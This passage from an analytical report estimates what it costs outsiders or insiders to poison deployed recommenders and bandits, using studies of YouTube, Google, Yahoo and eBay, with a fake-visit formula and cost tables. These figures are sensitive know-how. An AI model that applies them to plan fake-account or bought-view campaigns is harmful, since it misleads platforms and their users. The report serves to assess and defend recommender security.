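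Lists based on co-visits lack this correction. If 100 people see the promoted video and two watch it, the system records two more co-visits but nothing about the 98 who ignored it. The promotion can therefore produce genuine data that supports it. YouTube's formula partly offsets this, because each additional view of the video lowers its similarity to all the others. Yang and Gong continued their attacks throughout the three weeks, so their results don't show what happens after an attacker stops.

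How long a user's history kept affecting results varied a great deal. Xing and colleagues found that attacks on Google's short-term history lasted ten minutes or four searches, whichever came first. Of the 100 successful attacks they followed on its long-term history, 72 still worked after 60 more searches. YouTube based recommendations on videos that people had watched two weeks earlier.

### From 82 flips to accounts and money

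The largest attack on the Yahoo log flipped 82 of 8,000 records. An outsider can't flip other people's records, but can try to produce the same click-through rate with fake visits. If the target's rate is $r_0$ before the attack and $r_1$ afterwards, the number of fake visits is

$$V = N\,\frac{r_1-r_0}{1-r_1},$$

where $N$ is the number of genuine visits. This assumes that the site counts only clicks on articles it has displayed to that visitor. If it accepts clicks on any article, as review sites do with reviews, $N$ is the number of genuine displays of the target alone. With 400 displays of the target, as before:

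| Flipped records | Share of all rows | Fake clicks if the site accepts clicks on any article | Fake visits if it accepts only clicks on displayed articles | Fake visits compared with genuine ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.1% | 10 | 190 | 2.4% |
| 19 | 0.2% | 21 | 410 | 5.2% |
| 82 | 1.0% | 107 | 2,150 | 27% |

An insider who changes 1% of the log has the same effect on the article's average as an outsider who adds 27% to the site's traffic. These figures are rough because the calculation ignores contexts and uncertainty bonuses. The insider also chose the most influential records, and an outsider can imitate that choice only by making the fake visitors resemble the target group.

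The log also covered very little time. The full data set that Ma and colleagues used covers 190 minutes and either 243,667 or 171,667 visits (their totals are inconsistent). At that rate, 8,000 visits take six to nine minutes. The outsider would have to make 2,150 fake visits in that time, or at least 240 a minute, whereas the computer in the YouTube tests made about seven page views a minute.

To turn visits into money, suppose that the site counts one visit per account, its filter catches nothing and an account costs $1. The attack then takes 2,150 accounts and $2,150. The price of $1 is an assumption chosen for easy arithmetic. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

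| Changed assumption | Accounts | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,150 | $2,150 |
| The site accepts clicks on any article | 107 | $107 |
| The attacker needs only the effect of 9 flips | 190 | $190 |
| The site counts 20 visits per account | 108 | $108 |
| The filter removes 90% of fake visits | 21,500 | $21,500 |
| An account costs $0.10 | 2,150 | $215 |
| An account costs $10 | 2,150 | $21,500 |
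| The log covers a whole day at the same rate | 350,000–500,000 | $350,000–$500,000 |

The length of the log has the largest effect on how many fake visits an attack needs, changing the number by a factor of 160 to 230. On a page that updates every few minutes, an attack needs fewer fake visits but lasts only until the next update. Keeping the article in place all day takes as many fake visits in total as attacking the whole day's log.

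The limit on visits per account matters almost as much, especially with a longer log. If every account could make 480 counted visits a day, the rate of the ten eBay accounts, the attack on a full day's log would take about 730 to 1,030 accounts. At $1 each, they would cost less than half as much as the six-to-nine-minute attack with one visit per account.

An attack on a site that counts anonymous visits may not need any accounts. Xing and colleagues found 40,000 YouTube views on sale for $15 in 2013. At that price, 2,150 views would have cost 81 cents. The price of a view is a poor guide to the cost of a successful attack, though, because the seller may deliver views that the filter removes or that don't include a click on the right article.

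The argument that deployed recommenders are insecure because attacks need little false feedback is most convincing for a small site that accepts anonymous feedback on any item and rarely discards old data. It is much weaker when outsiders attack a busy news page that ties each click to a recommendation it made, limits what each account can contribute and keeps exploring. An insider who can edit the stored log avoids most of these obstacles on either kind of site.

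### Measuring an attack on a deployed bandit

None of these live studies measured what it costs to steer a deployed bandit. Yang and Gong come closest, using one computer and a network subscription of about $10 a month, not counting their own time, but they attacked lists based on co-visits. Xing and colleagues changed individual histories. Agarwal and colleagues describe a real bandit in detail but report no attack on it. The Amazon sellers show that people pay for false feedback on a live site, but not how much each false review changes what a learner recommends.

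An operator could make this measurement without misleading any visitors. Microsoft's system saved the random seeds, the order of the training records and the model version behind every decision, so engineers could reproduce a past run exactly. They could add a known number of fake visits to a copy of one day's log, retrain the model and use the genuine log to estimate how often the new policy would pick the target. Repeating this with and without the filter would show how much protection the filter gives. Training on the next day's genuine clicks would show how quickly the effect fades. A replay can't fully reproduce an attack in which the changed recommendations alter what visitors do next, but it would replace several of the assumptions in the table with measurements.
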